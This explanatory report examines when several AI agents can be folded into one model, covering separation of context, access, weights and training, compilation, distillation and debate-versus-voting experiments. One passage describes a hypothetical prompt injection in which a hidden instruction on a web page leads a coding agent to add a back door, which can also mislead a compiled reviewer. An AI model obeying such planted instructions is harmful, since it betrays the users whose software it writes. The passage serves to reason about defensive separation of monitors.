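# Which benefits of multiple AI agents depend on keeping them separate

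## What does it mean to fold several AI agents into one network?

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents work on one job and pass text to one another. Developers build such systems to write programs, search the web and check other agents' work. A single agent can often do the same job. According to *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, some developers spent months building elaborate teams of agents, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt. The teams also typically used three to ten times as many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, as a single agent did.

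Folding several AI agents into one network means replacing them with a single model that does their joint work. Some of the team's benefits should remain, while others may depend on keeping the agents separate. Which benefits remain depends on what "separate" means, and it can mean several things.

### Weights, contexts and agents

A network, or model, is one set of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks a token, partly by chance, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on what might count as an individual in such a system, notes that the same weights apply at every token, so a sequence of eleven tokens takes eleven passes through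 them. The context, which is the text and data available to the model during a run, is what differs between runs.

An agent is a running instance of a model with its own instructions, context and permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes what agents do with little or no human oversight: plan, carry out multi-step tasks, create files, act on the web and delegate to other agents.

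An agent is a run of a network, so ten agents may be ten runs of the same network. In 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days, all running on one internal research model. Sharing weights did not give the agents a shared memory. In early attempts they lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, and the work succeeded only after the researchers moved it to a platform with a shared map of which theorems to prove next. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) defines an instance as a conversation transcript combined with a model, and instances serving different users at the same time have no access to each other's memories.

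In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Claude agent that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether a court should count one agent or eighteen. That question is hard to settle for liability, but in this report's terms there are eighteen agents and one network.

An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question, with software averaging their answers or taking a vote. If the models disagree, a user has some reason to doubt the result. A monitor is a model that judges the actions of another model, called the policy. The classifiers released with Claude Fable 5 are an everyday example of monitors. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes them as separate AI systems that look for misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one of them triggers, a different model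 answers the request.

### Four ways to keep a coder and a reviewer apart

In a team of two agents, a coder changes a program and a reviewer accepts or rejects the change. With no separation at all, one run of one model writes the code and then reviews it in the same context. Everything that shaped the code, including any misreading of the request, is still in the context during the review.

The easiest remedy is to review the code in a separate context, where a second run of the same model gets the requirements and the finished code but not the conversation that led to it. Anthropic builds its "subagents", helper agents that a main agent can launch, this way. A subagent starts a fresh conversation with its own instructions, a task message from the main agent, its tool definitions and the project's notes file. It does not receive the main agent's conversation history, tool results or system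 prompt. If the coder wrongly concluded that some input could never occur, the reviewer starts without the reasoning behind that conclusion. Both runs still use the same weights, though, so they may both miss a type of bug that the network tends to overlook.

Separate access concerns what each agent may see or do. The sample reviewer in the same developer guide has tools for reading and searching files but none for editing them or running commands. Access and context can vary independently. For example, a reviewer might read the coder's entire transcript but be unable to edit the code. It might also have access to something the coder cannot open, such as a hidden set of tests.

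With separate weights, the coder and the reviewer run on different networks. A developer using subagents can arrange this with a single setting that assigns the reviewer to another Claude model. The developer hopes the two networks will miss different bugs, but this has to be tested, since different product names are little evidence of it.

Agents have separate training when they were trained for different purposes. For example, training might reward the coder for programs that pass tests and the reviewer for finding faults. Training changes weights, so agents with separate training end up with separate weights. But agents can also have separate weights without separate training, as when two networks start from different random numbers and learn the same task from the same data. Networks that start as copies can also be trained for different purposes. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues,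 2026) describes a model that grades a student model's reasoning step by step. The grader started from the student's own weights and was then trained to predict whether a given step is correct.

Real systems separate agents in some of these ways but not others. In the sample code of Anthropic's guide to multi-agent systems, a coding agent can read and write files, a verification agent can run tests, and each has its own context. Both run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the verifier has separate context and access but the same weights and training as the agent it checks. Describing a reviewer as "independent" therefore tells readers very little unless the description specifies in which respect.

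### Folding by prompting and folding by training

Compilation folds the agents into one network by prompting, without changing any weights. Their roles become steps or skills inside one context. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) treats an agent as a role description plus instructions for playing that role. The compiler breaks each role into capabilities and writes a skill for each one, with a short description for choosing the skill and instructions for carrying it out. The messages between agents become rules about the form each skill's output must take for the next skill to use it.

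In a test case close to the running example, Li compiles a team of coder, critic and refiner into a single call, in which the model writes, criticises and repairs code in labelled sections of one answer. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the team and the compiled version both scored 100%, and average token use fell from 1,400 to 749. The scoring checked only whether the code was valid Python syntax, so the perfect scores are almost no evidence of how good the criticism was. The agents were also barely separate to begin with, since Li confines the method to teams whose agents run on one model and read a shared history.

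Distillation folds several agents into one network by training a student model to reproduce the outputs of one or more teachers. In the main experiments of Luo and colleagues, five agents on one shared model debated each problem over several rounds, reading each other's reasoning before revising their own. The researchers kept reasoning that reached the correct answer, preferring cases where an agent corrected an initial mistake after criticism. They then trained single models on this material in several ways. One method had the student imitate the debaters' reasoning. Another rewarded good reasoning, using a grader that scored each step, and gave the steadiest gains. The trained student answers without any debate. Overall, distillation raised a single agent's performance by 4.8%, which left it slightly below the debating team.

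Definitions of distillation vary. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts any lasting transfer of know-how from a teacher agent to a student agent, provided the student can still use it once the teacher is gone. By that definition, a saved library of skills is also a product of distillation. The narrower definition is more helpful here because it separates changes to the weights from changes to the prompt, which leave the weights alone.

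Context distillation connects the two methods. It trains a model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with one. The technique goes back to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. It worked, but it took up space in the context and cost computation on every use. So they trained the model to minimise

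$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large corpus, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second probability distribution departs from the first. $p_\theta$ learns to make the same predictions without the prompt that $p_0$ makes with it.

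Context distillation differs from training on the text of the prompt. A language model shown the numbers 1 to 63 will predict 64. If it is trained on that list instead, it becomes more inclined to produce such lists, but it will not expect 64 as the next token. Context distillation aims to preserve the effect of showing the model the list. Askell and her co-workers came close to achieving this, with human raters preferring the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time. The team took this as weak evidence of a small loss.

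*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses the technique to train system prompts for medical and safety tasks into student models. In its version, the student learns from text it has generated itself, and this consistently beat the older approach on test accuracy. A developer could in principle train a reviewer's instructions into the coder the same way.

### Two networks side by side

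There is a quick argument that the whole subject is empty. Place the coder's network next to the reviewer's and call the pair one network. In each layer, the combined weights form a matrix with the coder's weights in one block, the reviewer's in another, and zeros elsewhere:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} W_{\text{coder}} & 0 \\ 0 & W_{\text{reviewer}} \end{pmatrix}$$

Given both inputs, this network computes exactly the two original outputs. One network can therefore do whatever two can, so no benefit could depend on having two.

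The construction is valid, but it leaves the two agents as separate as they were before. The zeros stop any number computed in the coder's half from reaching the reviewer's half. The halves share no weights, and each still receives only its own input. The agents lose some of this separation when the zeros become connections, when both roles use the same weights, or when the training signal for one half starts to alter the other.

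Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) demonstrate that last possibility in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. They trained each ensemble of image classifiers in two ways. Independent training minimised the average of the members' separate errors, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \mathcal{L}(f_j, y)$. Joint training treated the ensemble as a single model and minimised the error of its averaged prediction, $\mathcal{L}(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j f_j, y)$. Here $f_j$ is the prediction of member $j$, $y$ is the correct answer, $M$ is the number of members and $\mathcal{L}$ is the measure of error.

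Joint training did worse than independent training every time, even though it optimises the same quantity used to score the ensemble. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy after independent training and 62.7% after joint training. For three DenseNets, the figures were 70.6% and 60.8%. Jeffares and colleagues traced the loss to what they call learner collusion, in which members shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. The members look diverse on the training data, but this apparent diversity does not carry over to new images.

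A diagram of the ensemble would look the same in both conditions, which differed only in which errors influenced which weights. The size of the effect in small image classifiers doesn't indicate its size in language agents, but the example shows that counting the boxes in a diagram isn't enough to tell whether several agents have been folded into one network.

Whether several agents have been folded into one network depends on which weights they share and what information can pass between them, both in training and in use. The number of machines doesn't settle it either because, as Beckmann and Butlin note, one processor can handle several conversations in parallel, and successive steps of a single conversation may run in New York, Texas and California.

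### Two tests of a successful fold

A folded model might match the team's outputs on ordinary tasks, and it might also behave as the team would when something goes wrong. Success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

Suppose the coder opens a web page that contains a hidden instruction to add a back door to the program. A reviewer with a separate context has never seen the page and judges only the code. In a compiled version, the reviewing step's context includes the instruction, which can mislead it just as it misled the coding step. Before this, the two systems could have produced equally good programs on a thousand harmless requests.

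As defined, Li's standard of "behavioral fidelity" covers both situations, since it requires the folded system to have the same distribution of outputs as the team on every task. But the experiments compare average scores on three benchmarks, which is a much weaker check.

In distillation, a student network can perform well without closely matching its teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguish generalization, a student's performance on unseen data, from fidelity, how well it matches the teacher's predictions. When they distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design, the student sometimes scored higher than its teacher, which it could do only by failing to copy the teacher. With a small network on an easy digit-recognition task, the student matched its teacher on over 99% of test items, but with a larger network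 on harder images, it matched far less often.

High agreement can also mislead. A model that is right 75% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time must agree on at least 70% of items, even if neither learned anything from the other. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student language model's performance and its agreement with its teacher. Even the faithful students in these studies were shown to match their teachers only on ordinary test items. Learning how a coder and reviewer folded into one network handle a back door would require testing the network on code with a back door planted in it.

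Four benefits of a team may require real separation. Agents whose errors differ can catch or outvote each other's mistakes. Agents that explore in parallel can pursue several approaches without all being steered by one early idea. Agents with private information can keep a secret, or test a claim against evidence its author has not seen. An independent monitor can judge a policy's actions without having absorbed the reasoning behind them.

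## Which teams of agents can one model replace?

A single model can stand in for some teams more easily than for others. Li proposes a rule for telling which, based on the strict standard of behavioral fidelity. In symbols, for every task $x$ and possible output $y$:

$$P_{\text{team}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{compiled}}(y \mid x)$$

According to Li, a team is compilable if and only if it meets three conditions. The agents' messages must fit into one sequence without loss of information. Each agent's output must depend only on a history that all the agents share, so no agent has private state. All the agents must run on the same model. In this report's terms, the second condition excludes teams that rely on separate contexts, and the third excludes teams that rely on separate weights.

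### How the compiler works

Li describes a team as a loop over a history that begins with the task. A protocol picks an agent, the agent reads the history and adds its output, and this repeats until a stopping rule applies. A single agent with skills runs almost the same loop, but the model chooses its next skill from a list of short descriptions instead of handing over to another agent.

When the compiler turns the agents' roles into skills, it also decides whether the model can carry out each skill by reasoning alone or needs an outside tool. Compilation is worthwhile when choosing among skills uses fewer resources than passing messages among agents.

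Li sorts six common designs by whether they compile:

| Team | How it works | Compilable, according to Li |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Each agent passes its output to the next | Yes |
| Router and workers | A router assigns the work and an aggregator combines the results | Yes |
| Iterative refinement | A writer revises in response to a critic | Yes |
| Debate | A proponent and an opponent argue | No |
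| Parallel sampling | Agents answer independently and software keeps the best answer | No |
| Private information | Some agents have hidden state | No |

Li states the rule without a proof, and some of these verdicts don't follow from it.

### Testing the rule

Li lists debate as not compilable, yet some debates seem to meet all three conditions. For example, two copies of one model might debate whether a program is safe to release. They use the same weights, take turns, and read the whole transcript.

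Li's condition on messages does not support the verdict, even if read strictly. It requires the communication graph to have a topological ordering, which means the agents can be arranged so that every message travels forwards. Two debaters who answer each other have no such ordering, but neither do a writer and a critic who go back and forth, and Li counts them as compilable. If laying out the exchange turn by turn makes the writer and critic sequential, it does the same for the debaters.

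Li excludes debate because the agents have adversarial objectives, but the rule doesn't need a separate exclusion for such objectives. An objective in the prompt, such as "argue against release", is text like any other role description, and the compiler can turn it into a skill. If training gave the debaters opposing goals, they have different weights, and the requirement of a common model already excludes them. Debaters who keep private notes fail the requirement of a shared history. A compiled debate might still be worse, for example if a model argues less vigorously against a position it has just written, but only an experiment could show whether it is.

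Parallel sampling does break the rule, because each agent's draft is private until the software compares them. Two runs in separate contexts produce a pair of answers with probability

$$p(y_1 \mid x)\,p(y_2 \mid x),$$

whereas a model that writes both answers in one context produces them with probability

$$p(y_1 \mid x)\,p(y_2 \mid x, y_1).$$

When a model writes several answers in one context, the later answers depend on the earlier ones. If a model gets a certain question right in 60% of its runs, a majority vote over three separate runs is right about 65% of the time. If the later answers just repeat the first, the vote is right only 60% of the time. A developer can run the same model three times, so parallel sampling doesn't need a second network. One network can replace the team as long as it produces each answer in a separate context.

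The same reasoning casts doubt on one of Li's positive verdicts. A router might send three workers to research three subtopics, with each worker's history private until the aggregator reads it. In the compiled version, the model researches the second subtopic with its findings on the first already in its context. That may help or hurt, but it's a different process, so Li's verdict holds only for workers who share a history.

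Even a simple pipeline on one model may not compile exactly, because each agent's instructions are also private context. In a team, agent $i$ samples its output from $p(y \mid \phi_i, h)$, where $\phi_i$ is its own instructions and $h$ is the shared history. After compilation, the model samples that agent's output from $p(y \mid \phi_1, \dots, \phi_n, h)$, which includes every agent's instructions. A model may write code differently when its context also includes instructions to criticize that code next. Software could show the model only the current role's instructions, but then it would be running a multi-agent system with a shared transcript. Li's conditions work better as a guide to where compilation is likely to lose little performance than as a theorem about equivalence.

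The rule also doesn't cover permissions. Li's compiler pools the skills and tools of all the agents in one library. Even if only the coder could edit files in the original team, the compiled agent can edit them while it is reviewing. By Li's standard, the replacement is still perfect as long as the outputs match. But software enforced the restriction in the original team, while in the compiled agent it holds only if the model follows its instructions. A team can therefore meet all three of Li's conditions and still lose separate access when it is compiled.

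### What happened to the compiled teams

Li compiled three teams that met the conditions. Every agent and every compiled version used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages.

| Benchmark | Agents in the team | Team accuracy | Compiled accuracy | Average tokens, team → compiled |
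|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Decomposer, solver, verifier | 94% | 92% | 1,407 → 616 |
| HumanEval | Coder, critic, refiner | 100% | 100% | 1,400 → 749 |
| HotpotQA | Router, retriever, reasoner, aggregator | 84% | 88% | 4,359 → 1,816 |

Accuracy changed by between −2 and +4 points, while token use fell by about 54% on average and the time per task roughly halved. Most of the reduction came from not repeating the task, the instructions and the intermediate results in each agent's context. Li suggests that the compiled system did better on HotpotQA because a single context made it easier to combine the facts.

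The accuracy figures are weak evidence. Li doesn't report how many questions the tests used, but all six scores are even whole numbers, as they would be with 50 questions per benchmark. At that size, the loss on GSM8K is one question and the gain on HotpotQA is two. The HumanEval scores reflect only whether the code was valid Python. Even so, the tests make a collapse in ordinary performance unlikely for these small teams.

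These teams also had only three or four roles. A compiled version of a larger team has to choose among more skills, and Li tested this choice separately with made-up libraries of 5 to 200 skills. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked the right skill more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

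where $N$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy with few skills, $\gamma$ sets the steepness of the decline, and $\kappa$ is the library size at which accuracy halves. The estimates of $\kappa$ were about 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. Li calls the decline a phase transition, though the fitted curve for GPT-4o-mini falls fairly smoothly, passing through roughly 70% at 50 skills and 45% at 100.

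Similarity between skills reduced accuracy more than the number of skills did. The models made no mistakes with 20 distinct skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points when Li replaced those skills with ten pairs of similar ones. Some of the mistakes may have been harmless. Li describes the competing skills as different operations, such as averaging instead of adding, but the listed competitors of "Calculate Sum" are "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", either of which would give the right answer.

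In libraries of 60 or more skills, choosing a category first and then a skill within it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The category step does what a router agent does in a team, so a large team compiled into a single agent may need some of its original structure restored in the prompt.

### Distilling a debate

Luo and colleagues' AgentArk trains a single student model to replace a team of debating agents, one of the designs that Li excludes. The student doesn't have to match the team's output distribution, so Li's conditions don't limit what a developer can distill. The agents in the team can even run on different models.

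The five debaters, all copies of one teacher model, write their first solutions in separate contexts and revise them in up to two rounds. Another agent then summarises the final answer. A larger model checks each debater's answer against the known correct one. The pipeline searches for solutions that recovered from a mistake and for solutions that reach the same answer by different routes. For the main experiments, it produced about 2 million solutions to 342,000 questions.

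Luo and colleagues trained students on this material in three ways:

- In reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce a successful solution token by token, followed by the answer.
- Data augmentation gives the student up to three differently structured solutions to the same question.
- Process-aware distillation scores the student's own attempts with the step-by-step grader, known as a process reward model.

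The grader learns by comparison. It sees a step that agrees with the consensus of the debate alongside steps from other agents' solutions, and training pushes it to score the agreeing step higher. The student then writes a group of answers to each question. If answer $i$ gets a score of $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For a student with 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), this took about 20 hours on eight H100 chips, compared with about 6 hours on one chip for simple imitation. Once training is over, the developer can discard the grader and the debaters.

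The students' 4.8% average gain combines very different cases. The table shows some GSM8K scores for students that also trained on GSM8K questions.

| Student | Debating teachers | Student before training | Imitation | Data augmentation | Process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Five copies of Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Five copies of Qwen3-32B | 88.2 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
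| Gemma-7B | Five copies of Qwen3-32B | 51.1 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Five copies of Qwen3-32B | 41.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |

The top row is the purest case of folding, because one copy of a network is trained to capture the benefit of a debate among five copies of it. Process-aware distillation gained a quarter of a point there, and the other methods lost one or two points. The large gains came when a weak student, Gemma-7B, learned from the much larger and stronger Qwen3-32B. Part of what it learned was presumably how Qwen3-32B solves school mathematics, which a single teacher could have shown it. The solutions were also filtered using known answers, an advantage that a team doesn't have when it debates a new question.

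Training on the debate's reasoning had a benefit that training on answers alone did not. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with only the correct answers, its score fell from 88.2 to 81.4. But a model can also learn from its own reasoning. On GSM8K, self-distillation, where the student trains on its own solutions, gained 0.99%, while process-aware distillation gained 1.62%. Self-distillation therefore achieved more than half of the larger gain without a team.

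Other kinds of team produced much smaller gains than the 4.8% average. With AgentVerse, a framework that recruits agents as experts for each task, the best improvement was 0.36 points on GSM8K and 0.20 points on a set of medical exam questions. Self-consistency, where runs answer independently and then vote, gave gains of less than half a point. These results don't show that debate is a much better teacher, because the tests used only Qwen3-8B as the student. In comparable tests with that student, debate gave a gain of 0.9 points with process-aware distillation and losses of more than a point with the other methods. Teams of five different models improved Qwen3-1.7B by about half a point and Gemma-7B by 1.9 to 2.7 points.

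Using 10 or 20 debating teachers instead of five did not improve Qwen3-0.6B further and sometimes made it worse, while Qwen3-8B improved modestly, with diminishing returns. Luo and colleagues think the smaller student lacks the capacity to absorb long and varied solutions. That seems plausible, and it suggests that the student's capacity can limit folding a team into one model by training, regardless of how the team communicates.

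They also conclude that the grader's size matters more than the student's, but their figures don't support this. Enlarging the grader from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters left the smaller student's average score on GSM8K at 42.6% and raised the larger student's from 88.5% to 88.6%.

Luo and colleagues had another language model rate samples of the students' reasoning to see whether they had learned the habits of a debate as well as better answers. The average rating for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.4 for the untrained model to 4.1 after process-aware distillation, and the rating for finding errors rose from 2.0 to 2.8. In one example, the untrained model correctly counted 27 eggs, but then kept insisting that the answer was 24. The distilled model worked through the same four steps and stopped at 27.

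These ratings describe how reasoning looks on ordinary questions. Luo and colleagues did not test whether the student would reject a planted false step as often as the debaters would. Their robustness test measured how closely the wording of the student's answers to trick questions matched reference answers. The student also gives one answer where the team gave five, so a user can no longer see whether the debaters disagreed.

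### Several voices in one context

A model may learn to argue with itself even if nobody trains it on debates. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, often object to their own steps and change course. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models simulate a conversation among several perspectives, and that this is part of why they reason well.

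Researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models trained to follow instructions. They used a judge model to look for signs of conversation in the reasoning. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and 21.3 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective. On a chemistry problem, the judge model identified five voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions, but only one in DeepSeek-V3's.

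The count of voices is the weakest part of this evidence. Kim and colleagues checked the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It estimated the number of speakers well, and assigned 82% of the words to the right person with two speakers and 69% with four. But a chain of thought may not have a definite number of speakers, as a human debate does, so the judge could be splitting one train of thought into several voices.

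An experiment that changed a model's internal activity gives better evidence that the conversational style has an effect. The researchers found a pattern of activity in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that goes with surprise or realisation in conversation, as in "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy on Countdown puzzles, in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target, from 27.1% to 54.8%. Weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

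It's less clear that a "society" explains the gain. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results almost six more times per problem. Patterns chosen at random from those linked to conversation helped much less, beating unrelated patterns by only about 4 points. A tendency to stop and reconsider might account for much of the improvement, even if the model isn't simulating several speakers. Kim and colleagues estimate that the pattern also affects accuracy directly, apart from such habits, but that estimate depends on their statistical model.

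Their training experiments are closer to AgentArk. They rewarded Qwen-2.5-3B for correct answers and proper formatting on Countdown, and its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 training steps. Questions and disagreements became more common in its reasoning, although they weren't rewarded. Before reward training, the researchers also fine-tuned some models on dialogues among several characters and others on single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue-trained Qwen models reached about 38% accuracy and the others 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the accuracies after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. A Qwen model without this fine-tuning eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one, so at least in that case the dialogues mainly made training faster. Both models are small, and the tasks were number puzzles and spotting false political headlines.

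These voices share weights, training and permissions, and each voice's words enter the context from which the next voice is generated. Any accuracy they add therefore doesn't depend on separation. Sharing everything also means that a sceptical voice can't review an argument without having seen how it was produced, or consult a document that the other voices lack.

### Advice from commercial practice

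Evidence from business software covers larger systems than these experiments but includes few published figures. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to consider merging many of their subagents into the main agent. Across several customers' systems, a single agent with skills often did better work than a team of subagents, and was frequently cheaper and faster. It also often beat a single agent with one enormous prompt. Anthropic doesn't name the customers or say how it measured quality, and the article promotes the company's own tools for making the change.

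Many of the teams had copied the company's organisation chart, with one agent per department. One customer-facing system had a dozen specialists, which made it slow and inconsistent in tone. According to Anthropic's *Building agents*, such teams lose details whenever one agent hands work to another, and their agents' work often overlaps because nobody is responsible for the whole. A customer that compared its team with a single agent found the single agent about twice as fast.

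The recommended design resembles Li's but adds a step to keep the list of choices short. The agent sees brief descriptions of its skills, loads the full instructions only when it needs them, and finds tools by searching. According to *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade-press account of the guidance, Anthropic expects the choice of tools to get worse once a prompt contains 30 to 50 of them. Li's much older models began to struggle at around the same number of skills.

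Anthropic would keep subagents in three situations: when a single agent measurably deteriorates because its context is too full, when tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts that the system discards afterwards, and when a single agent keeps choosing the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions. One model can handle all three, since they call for separate contexts or shorter lists of tools and instructions. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, the ability to launch subagents improved Claude Opus 4.6's results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online.

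When a team is worthwhile, Anthropic recommends dividing it by context instead of by subject. Giving agents separate lines of research works well, as does using a reviewer that is deliberately not told how the work was done. Billing and shipping agents that constantly need each other's results are poorly divided, and Anthropic would merge them first.

Cornelißen also describes a company that merged its customer-support agents. The system became faster, but the main agent answered a question about a delivery date without looking it up. The shipping specialist would have looked it up, because that step was built into how the team handled every such question. In the merged system, the lookup was one skill among many, and the model could fail to choose it. Such a failure could easily go unnoticed in an average score. Anthropic therefore suggests folding in one subagent at a time, checking which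 tasks that used to succeed now fail, and running each task more than once. In one of its examples, a new failure appeared in only one of two runs.

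## How much of a team's advantage is only extra computation?

Five agents that debate for three rounds call a model fifteen times, while a single agent may call it once for the same question. If the team scores higher, the agents may have learned something from one another, or the extra calls alone may explain the difference. Anthropic leaned towards the second explanation for its own research agents in 2025. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, the company said such teams succeed mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

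A single model can also use more tokens, either by reasoning for longer or by having a developer run it several times and take a vote. Neither method needs agents that communicate, so comparing a team with one quick answer doesn't show how much of the team's advantage comes from teamwork rather than extra computation.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

*PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation; Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison might match: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools such as test suites. No experiment can match all six at once, so the method uses a one-sided rule. It credits a team with a gain only if the single-agent baseline used at least as much of the chosen resource as the team, and rules a gain out if a baseline did as well while using no more than the team.

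Debate costs more than the number of agents suggests, because every agent rereads the others' answers. For $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, counting the first answers as a round, a debate uses as many tokens as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers. Here $r$ is the share of a single run's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to the prompt it reads. With five agents, two rounds and $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$, this gives $10 + 10 = 20$. The fair opponent for that debate is a vote over 20 runs.

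### Debating and voting

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks and recorded the majority vote on their first answers. The copies then read one another's answers and revised their own. The vote uses only the first step of the debate, so it always takes less computation. The table shows average accuracy for two models, in percent.

| Model | Single run | Vote of five | Debate, two rounds of revision | Debate, five rounds |
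|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 69.1 |

The shorter debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single run. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's breakdown of that gain, drawing five answers and voting added more than 7 points, and the debate that followed lowered the score by about 3.

With Qwen, debate's lower average comes entirely from the simple arithmetic benchmark. Voting scored 99% there and debate scored 76%, less than a single run. Across the other six benchmarks, the two methods were about level. With Llama, debate lost to voting on five of the seven.

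Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of debate, in which an agent keeps a weight for each possible answer and adds one to an answer's weight whenever a peer gives it. Suppose an agent has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. A peer with the same weights has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, so hearing from it raises the agent's expected weight on that answer to 6.6 out of 11, which is still 60%. The process is a martingale, meaning that individual agents change their minds but on average don't move towards the truth.

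In this model agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. Debate can do better if wrong agents are easier to persuade than right ones. Let $a$ be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round, and $b$ the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If a fraction $p$ of agents are right, the change in one round is

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is positive only while $p < a/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$ the threshold is 75%, so debate would help agents that are right 60% of the time and harm agents that are right 90% of the time.

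Agents that have read one another's answers are also more likely to share a mistake, which makes the final vote less useful. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Five copies that debated all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate runs.

### Messages cannot add information to a shared context

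*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a general reason to expect a single agent to perform about as well as a team. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that a team's agents pass to each other. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$.

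The team computes its messages from $C$, perhaps with some randomness. $M$ can therefore be related to the answer only through $C$. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M).$$

A summary of a document can lose a clue, but it can't contain a clue that the document lacked.

The same reasoning applies to error rates. Suppose the last agent in a team reads only the other agents' messages and answers correctly 80% of the time. A single agent with the whole context could write the same messages for itself, apply the same rule to them, and also be right 80% of the time. The best possible single agent is therefore at least as accurate as the team.

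This argument assumes that one agent could see everything the team sees. If a reviewer can run hidden tests that the coder cannot open, the reviewer's messages contain information that the coder's context lacks, so the inequality doesn't apply between them. The argument also assumes that the agent uses its context perfectly. Real models overlook facts in long contexts, and a team that filters the text first might recover some of them.

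The inequality also leaves out the token budget. A single agent that imitates a team by writing out all the team's messages uses part of its budget on them. Taken at face value, the inequality would even imply that a model's own reasoning is pointless, since the model computes that reasoning from the context. Reasoning helps because working out what a context implies takes computation, even when the information is all there. The theorem shows that a team has no advantage in information when everything can be pooled, but it takes experiments to find out whether a team or a single agent makes better use of 1,000 tokens.

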